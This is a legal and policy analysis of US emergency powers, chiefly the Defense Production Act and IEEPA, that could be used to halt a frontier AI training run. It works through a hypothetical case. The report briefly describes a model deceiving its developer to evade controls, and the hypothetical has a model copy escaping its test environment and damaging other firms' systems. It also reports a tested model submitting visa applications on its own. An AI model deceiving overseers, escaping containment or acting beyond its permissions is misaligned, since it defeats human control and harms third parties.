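# Emergency legal powers a government could use to halt AI training

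## What would a government have to order, and what is an emergency power?

Emergency powers let a government legally act faster, or intervene more deeply, than it could in ordinary times. Governments have used them in wars, epidemics and fuel shortages. In 2026, people in the United States began to discuss a new use for them, stopping the training of an AI model. Training is the long computation that produces systems such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT. That September, the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, and President Trump replied that the government already had enough power over them.

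Congress has never passed a statute that expressly lets an official stop a training run. Lawyers instead look to laws on factory output, foreign transactions and exports, most of which are older than the technology. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of legal powers to interrupt AI systems, examines two newer laws on frontier models (the most capable ones), including California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Neither authorizes anyone to interrupt a model during or after a safety incident, even one in which the model has deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls. Whether an older law could be used to stop a training run depends on what the government would have to order and whom it would have to address.

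### How a training run works and who controls it

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are more or less random when training starts. The developer's program feeds in data in batches. For each batch, the model makes predictions, and the program measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. This repeats for weeks or months. A single chip would take far too long, so many chips share the arithmetic and exchange results over a fast network after each step. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on the role computing companies could play in regulation, puts the size of such clusters at thousands to tens of thousands of specialised chips. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives 10,000 or 100,000 for a frontier model.

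At that scale, chips fail constantly, so the program regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and whatever else it needs to resume. An engineer can quickly end the run with a command and lose only the work since the last checkpoint. The halt is also easy to undo, because anyone with that checkpoint, the training code and enough chips can resume from the same point.

As many as three companies may be able to stop a training run. The developer controls the software and knows where the checkpoints are and which employees can copy them. Developers often rent their chips from a cloud provider, which can suspend the account or disconnect the machines without the developer's consent. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes four roles for providers: protecting intellectual property, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules against those who break them.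 The data-centre owner, which may be the cloud provider or its landlord, supplies the building, electricity and cooling. It can cut the power, but that would also stop everything else on the same supply.

An order to the developer would stop training most cleanly, since only the developer can account for the copies. If the developer refused, the government could order the cloud provider to act instead. Either order would depend more on people and buildings than on advanced technology. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded the tools a halt might need for readiness. They found no technological hurdle to inspecting data centres or imposing controls there, such as kill-switches for chips. They rated software monitoring and controls built into the chips themselves as low in readiness, meaning that a tool has no working prototype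 or that important aspects of it are still undefined. The three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours restraint on AI development, and they call their grades preliminary.

### What a halt order would have to contain

A halt order, meaning a binding government instruction to stop a training run, would have to cover similar future runs as well as the current one. If it named only the current run, the developer could start a nearly identical one the next day.

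A government would have to decide separately what to do with the weights. The more practical order is to keep the checkpoints where they are, cut off access to them, and hand over a list of the copies and the people who can reach them. If the government ordered deletion instead, nobody could be sure that it had worked. Barnett points out that the weights of the leading open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk, and that a state could probably never prove to other states that it had destroyed every copy. A domestic regulator would face a milder version of the same problem. Investigators would also want the weights, to find out what went wrong.

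A halted training run could also restart on another provider's chips, at a foreign subsidiary, or at another company that has obtained a checkpoint. Barnett notes that most AI computing capacity is in relatively few large data centres, so the government has few places to watch. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes how this could change. If developers learn to train large models over a loose network of small machines, there may be no obvious party for an official to send an order to.

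A halt also becomes harder to maintain over time. Barnett collects estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 33,000 a year later at the slow end and under 2,000 at the fast end. This hardly matters for a two-week order, but an order meant to last a year would have to cover much smaller clusters by its end than at its start.

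The order must also define what counts as training. After the main run, developers put a model through post-training, a series of smaller runs that teach it to follow instructions and use tools. Barnett and colleagues treat restricting training, restricting post-training and restricting inference (running the finished model) as separate capacities. An order that covered only the main run would let the developer keep improving its last checkpoint with far less hardware. According to *The Law of Stop*, SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run, the model and every derivative of it under their control. It would also have required them to weigh the risks of the shutdown itself.

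### Stopping training and withdrawing a model

Stopping a training run is physically much easier than withdrawing a model that people already use. Barnett notes that a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a cluster of only a few. Once copies have spread, a government would have to watch small clusters everywhere, so he argues for acting before a dangerous model exists. A half-trained model inside one company is about as easy to contain as it will ever be. However, a model good enough to do AI research can speed up progress through inference alone, so a government that stopped the training but let the developer keep using the latest checkpoint internally might slow AI progress less than it expected.

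Most regulatory tools apply to things that somebody sells or ships, such as when officials recall a product, hold goods at a border or refuse an export licence. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic of 12 June 2026 (the Fable-Mythos directive) likewise barred foreign nationals from two models already on the market. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the company responded by switching them off for every customer. A model in training has no customers and has not been shipped, so an order to stop the training has to be based on something else, such as the chips, the leased computing service, the foreign engineers on the staff or the danger to the public.

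### Emergency powers in American law

The President has no general authority to command private companies. Each order must be authorized by a statute or the Constitution, and the Constitution alone is rarely enough. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to keep them working during the Korean War, because no statute allowed it. Presidents therefore look for a statute, and Congress has written more than a hundred provisions that become available once the President declares a national emergency.

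The National Emergencies Act of 1976 governs those declarations. Congress passed it after a Senate committee found that emergencies dating back to 1933 were still in force. Under the Act the President must declare the emergency, name the statutory provisions he intends to use, publish the declaration and send it to Congress. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. Every six months each house of Congress is supposed to consider a vote on ending it. Congress can end it by joint resolution, but the President may veto that, so opponents usually need two-thirds of both houses.

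These limits have proved weak. Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* reports that President Trump has just extended the emergency George W. Bush declared three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which has now been renewed 25 years in a row. When it was renewed in 2017, Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice objected that emergency powers are meant to cover the time until Congress can act, and that Congress had already had plenty of time. An emergency declared over AI would probably not end on its own.

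The Act only makes powers in other statutes available, so an order to halt AI training would have to rest on one of those statutes. Judges have seldom second-guessed a president's view that an emergency exists. They concentrate on the order itself, and will decide whether the statute authorises the particular measure, whether officials followed the required procedure, and whether the order violates the Constitution. They can also block the order while the case goes on.

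Some of the powers most often mentioned for AI need no declaration under the 1976 Act. These include the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, which lets the President direct industry for national defence, and the export control laws. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which covers transactions with a foreign interest, does need one. In the debate over AI, "emergency power" has come to mean any existing authority that officials could use within hours or days.

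### The claim that existing law is enough

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that the industry slow its pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him. Trump replied two days later on Truth Social. *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe* (Acharya and Jackson) quotes him as writing, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" He added that his administration had already stopped people in the industry, including Amodei, from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. He names no statute in that article or in MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*, which covers the same posts.

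Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, a Fox News report of 18 September, reports that Trump holds that the DPA and existing national security laws already let the government rein in threats from AI. He had also spoken about the DPA in June, when he said that he had the power, would consider using it, and might not have to, according to *Трамп допустил использование госконтроля над разработчиками ИИ* by TASS, the Russian news agency. The day after the Fox report, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*, he instead relied on the "already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System" as the safeguard and promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry. Prosecutors and civil courts mostly deal with harm after it has happened, which is different from stopping a training run overnight.

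Phillips also reports that experts replied with a warning that these Cold War-era tools have never been tested against frontier models. Lawyers had voiced similar doubts earlier in the year. An article on Lawfare, a national security law website, called the DPA's broader powers "largely untested". In February, when the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA to obtain Anthropic's technology on its own terms, the attorney Joel Dodge told the Associated Press that this would be "without precedent under the history of the DPA" (*What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, 2026). Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, went further and argued that neither the DPA nor IEEPA would support a compulsory review of models before release.

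None of this settles whether a halt order would stand. Dodge was discussing orders that force a company to supply something. Ball and Frazier were discussing orders that force companies to submit models for testing, and much of their argument concerns the DPA's provisions on gathering information, which a halt order would not depend on. They also argue that the government would struggle to find a clear basis in the DPA for covering a model with little direct connection to a specific defence effort, and this point applies better to a halt order. "Untested" also means that no court has yet refused such an order.

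The administration has since taken a milder step. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reported on 13 October that a new federal Super Intelligence Task Force was telling AI companies to report rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately. A State Department spokesman said the instruction was a response to an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. A company can often fix a fault without ending a training run, so the instruction as reported falls short of a halt order.

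### One case and five tests

An imaginary case makes general claims about existing law easier to check. An American-owned company is some weeks into a large training run in the United States. It leases the chips from a cloud provider, in a data centre owned by a third firm. It has not released the model, sold access to it or sent a copy abroad. The engineers with access to the weights include US citizens and foreign nationals. One night, while engineers are testing a copy of the half-trained model, the copy gets out of its test environment and damages the computer systems of several other companies. Officials want the run stopped by morning. The developer believes it has fixed the fault and wants to continue.

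These details were chosen to make the case difficult. Because the owners and chips are American, laws about foreign transactions have little to apply to, and because the model is unreleased, product regulators have nothing to recall. The foreign engineers do give the government an opening, since US export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign person as an export even inside the country. The chips are also leased, so the government could address an order to someone other than the developer.

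Five questions decide whether a given power would work in this case:

1. Reach: does the power cover this run, with these owners, these chips and this staff? A power over foreign-owned companies, or over goods in trade, may fail here whatever its other merits.
2. Trigger: what must have happened, and who must say so, before officials can use it? Some statutes require a threat from abroad, others a link to national defence, and an accident at an American company may be neither.
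3. Speed: how long does it take to get from a decision to a binding order? A duty to give notice, hold a hearing or publish a rule can use up weeks, during which the run continues and the number of checkpoints grows.
4. Durability: would the order survive a lawsuit, and for how long could the government keep it in force? The developer would probably ask a judge to suspend it within days.
5. Enforcement: what happens if the developer refuses, or complies on paper and restarts the run somewhere else? A fine that arrives a year later may weigh little against a model worth billions, so it matters whether officials can also give orders to the cloud provider and can check for themselves that the chips have stopped.

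## Can the Defense Production Act be used to stop work as well as to demand it?

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950, a few months into the Korean War, to help the Truman administration supply the fighting. Later presidents have mostly used it to increase the supply of goods, from missiles to baby formula. Stopping a training run would mean using it to restrict an activity instead. The Act's wording is more open to this use than its reputation suggests, but the government would have to explain how halting the run helps national defence.

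### The two powers in section 101

*Priority in contracts and orders*, the U.S. Code's text of Section 101, gives the President two separate powers. The priorities power lets him make a company accept a contract he considers necessary or appropriate for national defence and perform it before its other work. The allocation power lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for the same purpose, "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks fit. AI chips are materials, rented computing is a service and a data centre is a facility, so the allocation power covers nearly everything a training run needs except the engineers.

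Neither power requires a declared emergency, a foreign enemy or a foreign owner. The President only has to judge that the order would promote the national defence, a term Congress has expanded to include homeland security and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". If the escaped model in the imaginary case had damaged a power company's systems, officials could argue that stopping the run protected critical infrastructure. That argument would be much weaker if the victims were three online shops.

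Section 101(b), which Congress added in 1952, limits both powers. The President may not control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting civilian supply badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship". An order rationing AI chips across the country would require these findings, but an order about one company's leased chips probably would not, because it would not control general distribution. The findings need not take long. In March 2020 President Trump made them for masks, ventilators and other medical supplies in one sentence of an executive order, five days after he declared the COVID-19 emergency.

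### What a directive can require

The President has delegated these powers to several departments, and the Commerce Department handles most of industry. Under its rules on allocation orders, reproduced in eCFR's *Allocation Actions*, officials can issue a directive that requires a company to take or refrain from particular actions. Two of the examples in Section 700.33 are close to what a halt order would need. A directive can require a company to "stop or reduce production of an item" or "prohibit the use of selected materials, services, or facilities". The Energy Department's own allocation rule, reprinted by FindLaw, defines a directive in the same words.

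The rules let officials order a company to stop. For a training run, the example about prohibiting use fits better than the one about production, because a developer could dispute that a half-trained model is an "item" in production. Commerce could forbid the developer to train on a named cluster, or on any cluster above a certain size. It could also cap the chips available for training by issuing an allotment, which sets the maximum quantity of a material, service or facility for a specific use. Either order could cover a nearly identical run that the developer started the next day.

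Under the same rules, Commerce may issue such an order only if there is too little of some material, service or facility to meet defence requirements through priority contracts, or if those contracts would threaten severe and prolonged disruption to the civilian economy. Commerce must also spread the burden fairly among suppliers and may not make any company give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. Officials wrote these conditions with shortages in mind, not dangerous training runs.

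### The case for using it to halt a run

A government lawyer would begin with the breadth of the word "allocate" and the discretion the statute attaches to it. The wording comes from wartime statutes of the early 1940s, under which the government ended civilian car production in 1942. In *Steuart & Bro. v. Bowles* (1944), officials had cut off a Washington fuel-oil dealer's supply of oil to resell because it had ignored the rationing rules. The dealer argued that this was a punishment Congress had never authorised, but the Supreme Court held that keeping scarce oil from a wasteful distributor was a way of allocating it. The lawyer would say that when Congress used nearly the same words in the DPA in 1950, it knew that allocating something could mean denying it to someone.

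The lawyer would also want the order to assign the chips to other work. Suppose the government needs a lot of computing at once to trace copies of the escaped model and repair the systems it damaged. Commerce could direct the cloud provider to divert the cluster to that work, which is another example in section 700.33. Training would stop because the chips were in use.

A priority contract might achieve the same thing without an allocation order. The government would rent the whole cluster, and the provider would have to serve it before other customers. At an assumed price of $2 an hour per chip, 100,000 chips would cost $4.8 million a day, which is affordable for a short time. However, the developer could still resume training from its last checkpoint with another provider. To prevent that, officials would need an order forbidding the training itself, which has the least legal support of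 any part of the plan.

### The case against

The developer's lawyers would reply that Congress wrote the Act to increase supply. The opening findings of the U.S. Congress' *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950) are about whether American industry can supply what national defence needs. One finding does describe diverting materials and facilities "from ordinary use to national defense purposes" when the government cannot otherwise meet its needs in time, but idle chips have not been diverted to any defence purpose. In the 1944 case, the fuel oil withheld from one dealer was available for others to sell, so a judge could accept everything in that case and still conclude that a plain ban on training allocates nothing. The Court also made clear that officials could not use the allocation power simply to punish.

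The conditions in Commerce's rules would help the developer too, because courts generally hold an agency to its own regulations. Commerce could change them, but section 709 of the Act requires a public comment period. Commerce may postpone this by issuing a temporary rule if it finds the need urgent. The President may be able to avoid the conditions more quickly by signing the order himself and arguing that they do not bind him, since section 101(d) requires rules only from agency heads to whom he delegates the power. The dispute would then be only about the statute, including whether a ban counts as an allocation.

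Opponents of a halt would also point out that the Act's original Title II let the government requisition private property, and that Congress allowed it to lapse on 30 June 1953. This is a good argument against using the DPA to seize a data centre or a model's weights, but a weaker one against an order to stop, since the developer would keep both. More importantly, Congress that year kept the section 101 powers for defence production but largely ended their use in the civilian market, except where defence demand had caused serious shortages. A commercial AI model is a civilian product, although the wording of the limit covers only the general distribution of materials.

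Modern practice also favours the developer. No recent president has used the allocation power to ban an activity because it was dangerous. The nearest example is an April 2020 Federal Emergency Management Agency rule that stopped companies from exporting certain masks and gloves without the agency's approval. That was a prohibition, but its purpose was to keep the goods for American users. The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic in February 2026 was likewise meant to obtain a product.

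In November 2026, the Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* relayed a Washington Post report that Defense Secretary Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had considered using the DPA to press the board of the chip maker Nvidia to rehire Jensen Huang as chief executive. The Act gives the President no say over who runs a company, but an administration official told the Washington Post that the government could instead force Nvidia to shift production to less profitable military projects. A Pentagon official denied that Hegseth, Feinberg or the responsible under secretary had made any such proposal. If the report is right, some officials already see the Act as a way to take commercial capacity from a company that displeases them. A developer fighting a halt order would surely cite this to suggest that the stated defence purpose was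 a pretext.

I think the Act's text and history support the developer against a plain ban, but the government has the stronger case if its order sends the chips to real defence work.

Even then, under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, a judge might require clearer authorization from Congress than the word "allocate" before letting a president suspend work worth billions of dollars.

### The imaginary run

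The Act's greatest strength is its reach, since it applies to any company in the United States. Commerce could issue orders to the developer, the cloud provider and the data-centre owner on the same night, even if all three are American and the model is unreleased.

The legal case for using the Act is weakest on whether the conditions for invoking it are met. The President doesn't need to declare an emergency, but he does need a link to national defence, and an accident that damaged several companies' computers may or may not provide one. If officials follow the Commerce Department's existing rules, there must also be a shortage.

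The government can use the Act quickly compared with most regulatory powers. Before it issues an allocation order, Commerce must write a plan that includes a formal determination that the action supports the national defence, a list of the facilities affected, the planned dates and the likely effect on the civilian market. The rules require no waiting period or hearing. A team that had drafted the papers in advance could probably finish overnight, while one starting from nothing might take several days. Commerce can then send the order directly to the companies, which must carry out as much of it as they can and say immediately if they cannot fully comply.

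Each order must have a start date and an end date, so a long halt would need a series of orders or one with a distant end date. Meanwhile, the developer would be asking a court to block the halt.

Under section 103, anyone who wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is small for an AI developer, since $10,000 buys about three minutes on 100,000 chips at the price assumed above. The prison term is a more serious threat because it applies to individual executives and engineers. Section 706 also lets the government ask a court for an injunction, and a company that defied one would be in contempt of court. If the developer refused to comply, its cloud provider would still have little reason to risk prosecution on its behalf.

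### Finding out what the developer is doing

Officials would also need to know where the checkpoints are and whether the chips have stopped. Section 705 lets the President demand reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony where necessary or appropriate to administer or enforce the Act.

President Biden used the DPA to collect this kind of information in his October 2023 executive order on AI. The order directed the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report their training plans, who held the weights, how the weights were protected and the results of safety tests. Until Commerce set its own threshold, this applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Companies also had to report the location and size of any very large computing clusters they had. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports,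 but it never finalized the rule, and Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

Critics said Biden was using a wartime supply law for general oversight of an industry. Officials enforcing a halt order would have a stronger legal basis for demanding information, since they would be checking compliance with a specific order, but only if that order was valid. Because the reporting scheme has ended, officials might have to spend the first hours of a crisis finding out which clusters to watch.

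### Protection for companies that comply

A cloud provider that cuts off a customer would normally risk a large claim for breach of contract. Section 707, which is in the U.S. Code under the heading *Liability for compliance with invalid regulations*, removes most of that risk. Nobody is liable for damages or penalties that result from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A provider could therefore comply and leave the developer to dispute the order with the government. Section 707 does not require the government to reimburse anyone's losses, and in 1996 the Supreme Court rejected an attempt by makers of the herbicide Agent Orange to use it to recover their costs. The protection also requires an actual order, so it would not cover a provider that acted on a telephone call from a concerned official.

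Rival developers that agreed among themselves to pause training could face an antitrust case, because competitors generally may not agree to restrict what they produce. Section 708 lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement and gives the participants a defence to antitrust claims. The Attorney General must first find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose. Section 708 may be the part of the DPA that best fits the calls for a slower pace that Amodei and other chief executives made in September 2026. No company would be forced to take part, so the dispute over the meaning of "allocate" would not arise, but the agreement would still need a national defence purpose.

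In June 2026, Trump used section 708 to authorise the Defense Secretary to arrange agreements among munitions makers (CBS News, *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*). The authorisation took nine months to prepare, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. An agreement negotiated from scratch after an accident would come much too late to stop the imaginary run. Developers and officials could negotiate one in advance, with a plan for pausing within hours, but any company could still refuse to take part.

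### An Act that keeps expiring

Most of the DPA is temporary. Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) counts at least 53 renewals since 1950. In October 1990 Congress extended the Act by five days and then by fifteen, after which it lapsed until August 1991. Congress backdated that renewal and the next two to cover the gaps, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter* record. The Act lapsed again in October 2025. In November Congress revived it until 30 January 2026, and later moved the expiry date to 30 September.

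The deadline now appears to be 11 December 2026. The National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports that the stopgap funding law Trump signed on 2 September extended various expiring authorities to that date. The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) predicts that Congress will either pass a large package before then or extend them again into early 2027.

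If the Act lapsed, the President would lose the general priorities and allocation powers and section 705. Sections 707 and 708 would survive, as would section 104, which restricts certain uses of the Act, and section 721, which covers reviews of foreign investment. A 1975 law also preserves the 1975 version of a narrow power to allocate materials and equipment to maximise domestic energy supplies. The government could therefore still sponsor a voluntary pause but could not use section 101 to order one. A halt order already in force would be in doubt, because the termination clause protects contracts, commitments and other obligations that parties entered into before the lapse, and an order that a company never agreed to fits that description poorly.

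The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 7688, would extend the expiring powers to 2031, raise the maximum fine under section 103 to $100,000, and send all civil challenges to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The bill deletes the words "or appropriate", so the President would have to find an order "necessary" for national defence. Control of the civilian market would require a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, and could last no more than a year, with one extension of up to 180 days.

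The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the emergency condition as a limit on all use of Title I, which contains section 101. But the bill attaches the condition only to section 101(b), so an order to a single developer might still not require an emergency declaration. For a halt order, deleting "or appropriate" could matter more, because officials would find it harder to show that stopping one run was necessary to the national defence than that it was a sensible precaution.

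The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 on 15 April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June has the same limits on civilian-market control and was apparently meant for the annual defence authorisation bill. The House passed its version of that bill in July. A Senate vote to begin debate on it failed, and there had been no further floor action there by late October.

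## Does IEEPA reach a training run inside the United States?

The DPA covers any company in the country but needs a link to national defence, while IEEPA needs a link to a foreign country, and the imaginary run has very little connection to one. Presidents cite IEEPA more than any other emergency statute, mostly to impose sanctions, so officials have plenty of practice writing orders under it. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, count 69 emergencies that relied on it between 1977 and January 2024, 39 of them still in force.

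Congress deliberately required a foreign link in IEEPA. The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 had grown into a power over the domestic economy. In March 1933 President Roosevelt relied on it to close every US bank for four days, although the country was at peace. President Hoover's attorney general had warned that such an order would have only "shoe string" legal support. Congress approved the closure three days later and extended the Act to peacetime emergencies. In 1977 it limited the Act to wartime again and wrote IEEPA for other emergencies. The Senate committee said IEEPA would not grant authority to regulate "purely domestic economic transactions".

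The clauses on bank payments show the change. The 1917 Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, covers payments through any bank. IEEPA covers them only if a foreign country or foreign national has an interest in them, so the President could not use it to stop an American developer from paying an American cloud provider.

### An emergency that starts abroad

The President can declare an emergency quickly, but under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) the threat must be "unusual and extraordinary" and have its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". He must consult Congress beforehand if possible, and immediately afterwards send it a report explaining, among other things, why he thinks the threat comes from abroad. Each new threat needs its own declaration, so he could not attach a halt order to the emergency declared after the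 September 2001 attacks.

In the imaginary case, an American model damaged American companies from an American data centre. Officials might point out that the escaped copy had reached foreign servers and was attacking from there. They might also argue that a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights while the developer's controls were failing. The risk of theft is a serious threat with a foreign source, but it justifies securing the weights more than stopping the training.

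Judges might accept either argument, since they seldom second-guess a declaration. They have looked more closely at whether the measure addresses the declared threat, because the President may use IEEPA only "to deal with" that threat. In May 2025 the Court of International Trade struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed over drug trafficking, partly because pressuring foreign governments did not itself deal with the smuggling. The Supreme Court later rejected IEEPA tariffs on a different ground, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*.

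### A foreign interest in the property

Even in a valid emergency, IEEPA gives the President power only over certain property. Its main clause lets him prohibit the "use" or "transfer" of, and many other dealings in, "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". Training a model is clearly a use of chips, but it is harder to show that a foreign country or national has an interest in them.

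The Treasury Department, which runs most sanctions, counts indirect foreign interests in property as well as direct ones, and courts have largely accepted this. In 2002 Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity that the government suspected of supporting terrorism, argued that IEEPA did not cover an American corporation's assets. The federal appeals court in Chicago disagreed, because IEEPA's reach depended on who stood to benefit from the property rather than who legally owned it. But the charity raised money to spend abroad, whereas a developer training a commercial model on leased chips is not holding them for anyone overseas.

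If a foreign fund owned shares in the developer, the President could freeze the shares, but the run would continue. A shareholder generally does not own a company's equipment, and the Treasury usually extends a freeze to a whole company only when sanctioned people own at least half of it.

A foreign lender could matter more, because some cloud providers borrow money to buy chips and pledge the chips as security. If a foreign bank held such a claim over the training cluster, a judge who took "any interest" literally might accept the claim as the foreign interest IEEPA requires. The developer would reply that the loan had nothing to do with the danger. It could also move to a cluster without foreign debt.

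Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, but that is a weak basis for an order. The President could block new imports. However, the hypothetical cluster is already running, and a manufacturer normally keeps no interest in a chip after selling it.

Foreign engineers have an interest in their own employment contracts and in any shares they hold. An order blocking those contracts might stop them from working, but their American colleagues could continue the training run. Officials could not rely on the interests of foreign customers, because a model still in training has no customers. For models already on sale, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the government could require a safety evaluation before an American developer sells subscriptions abroad. This would put pressure on a company with large foreign revenue,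 but it would not give officials direct control over training.

IEEPA could plausibly be used to stop a training run inside the United States if the developer were a foreign company renting American chips, but not if it were an American company. The foreign company's lease would be property in which a foreign national had an interest, so the President could order the cloud provider to end it. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule under IEEPA that would require American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers and report any deal with them that could lead to the training of a powerful model usable for malicious hacking.

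### Freezing first and investigating later

After the September 2001 attacks, Congress amended IEEPA to let the government block property during an investigation. Officials could claim that they needed time to trace foreign interests in the developer, and freeze its assets in the meantime. The Treasury often freezes everything and then issues licences for the dealings it allows. Here it could license payroll, security work and the storage of checkpoints, but not training. The cloud provider would then break the law if it kept the run going.

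In February 2006 the Treasury used IEEPA to freeze the assets of KindHearts, an Ohio charity, while it investigated possible links to Hamas. In 2009, more than three years into the freeze, a federal judge ruled that the government should have obtained a warrant and had not properly told the charity why it was acting. An AI developer could afford to get to court within days, and officials would need some real reason to suspect a foreign interest. But if they only wanted a week's pause, they might get it before a judge ruled.

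IEEPA's penalties are also much heavier than the DPA's. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The civil penalty can be twice the value of the transaction. At the price assumed earlier, a week on 100,000 chips costs $33.6 million, so the penalty could reach $67.2 million if the government treated that week's lease as the transaction. A provider that cut off its customer while relying on the order in good faith would be immune from lawsuits. An order could also last for years, since Casey and colleagues found that IEEPA emergencies run for nearly nine years on average. These advantages only matter if the government can show a foreign interest or persuade a judge to wait while it looks for one.

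### Executive Order 13873

Trump signed Executive Order 13873 in May 2019, declaring an emergency over foreign adversaries' ability to exploit American information and communications networks. The order lets the Commerce Department prohibit the purchase, installation or use of technology from companies that a foreign adversary owns, controls or can direct, if the deal poses an undue or unacceptable security risk. Commerce's list of adversaries includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In June 2024 Commerce used the order to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States.

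Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that Executive Order 13873 would have been a poor basis for the Fable-Mythos directive, because the order concerns imports and requires a finding about foreign adversaries. An American model is not foreign technology, so the order does not cover it.

Commerce might have more success with the equipment around the chips. Chinese companies make many of the optical parts that carry data between chips in large clusters, and training cannot continue without that network. If Commerce found that those parts created a serious risk of sabotage, it could order the provider to stop using them. But the provider could then install parts from another supplier and restart the run. Commerce's rules also normally give a company 30 days to respond before a final decision, and the hypothetical run might be finished by then.

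### TikTok, WeChat and the exemption for information

Trump also relied on the emergency declared in Executive Order 13873 when he signed two orders on 6 August 2020 to try to ban the video app TikTok and the messaging app WeChat. On 18 September the Commerce Department announced that American app stores could no longer distribute either app and that American companies could no longer provide them with hosting and other network services. A halt order would require a cloud provider to cut off service in much the same way. The foreign interest was easy to show because Chinese companies owned both apps.

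The TikTok ban failed because of the Berman Amendment, a 1988 change to IEEPA that Congress widened in 1994. It prevents the President from using IEEPA to regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "information or informational materials", whatever their format. The government argued that it was regulating business services, not videos. Judge Carl Nichols, in Washington, blocked the app-store ban on 27 September 2020, hours before it was due to start, because stopping those services would indirectly stop people sharing videos across borders. A Pennsylvania judge blocked the remaining restrictions in October, in a case brought by three people who made videos for TikTok, and Nichols did the same in December.

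Judge Laurel Beeler, in San Francisco, blocked the WeChat ban for a different reason. The day before it was due to take effect, she found serious questions about whether it violated users' freedom of speech. No appeals court had decided whether either ban was lawful when President Biden withdrew the orders in June 2021.

*TikTok v. Trump and the Uncertain Future of National Security Based Restrictions* (2023) concludes that IEEPA's reach over data is unclear, even though courts defer heavily to the President, and that Congress may need to pass new laws. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

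The Berman Amendment would help the imaginary developer less than it helped TikTok, because a training run inside one data centre neither imports nor exports anything and has no users exchanging messages. The exemption would matter more if the government relied on a flow of information to show a foreign interest. For example, the government might argue that foreign authors have an interest in the run because their copyrighted books are in the training data, but the exemption protects books.

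The Berman Amendment could also leave a gap in a halt order. To stop the developer from restarting abroad, officials would want to forbid it to export a checkpoint, but Bullock and colleagues say it is uncertain whether weights count as informational materials. The developer could argue that a file of numbers is information in any format. The government could answer that weights work more like a machine than a publication, and that the exemption covers only finished material, which a half-trained model is not. The export control laws have no Berman Amendment, so officials would probably use them for the weights even if they used IEEPA for the chips.

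### The 2026 order on the power grid

On 26 August 2026 Trump signed an order that tests how far IEEPA extends over equipment already in American hands. It concerns foreign-made equipment in the bulk-power system, meaning the power stations and high-voltage lines that supply the country. The official filing, the Federal Register's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), numbers it Executive Order 14421, though the White House's version (2026), published under the same title, numbers it 14420.

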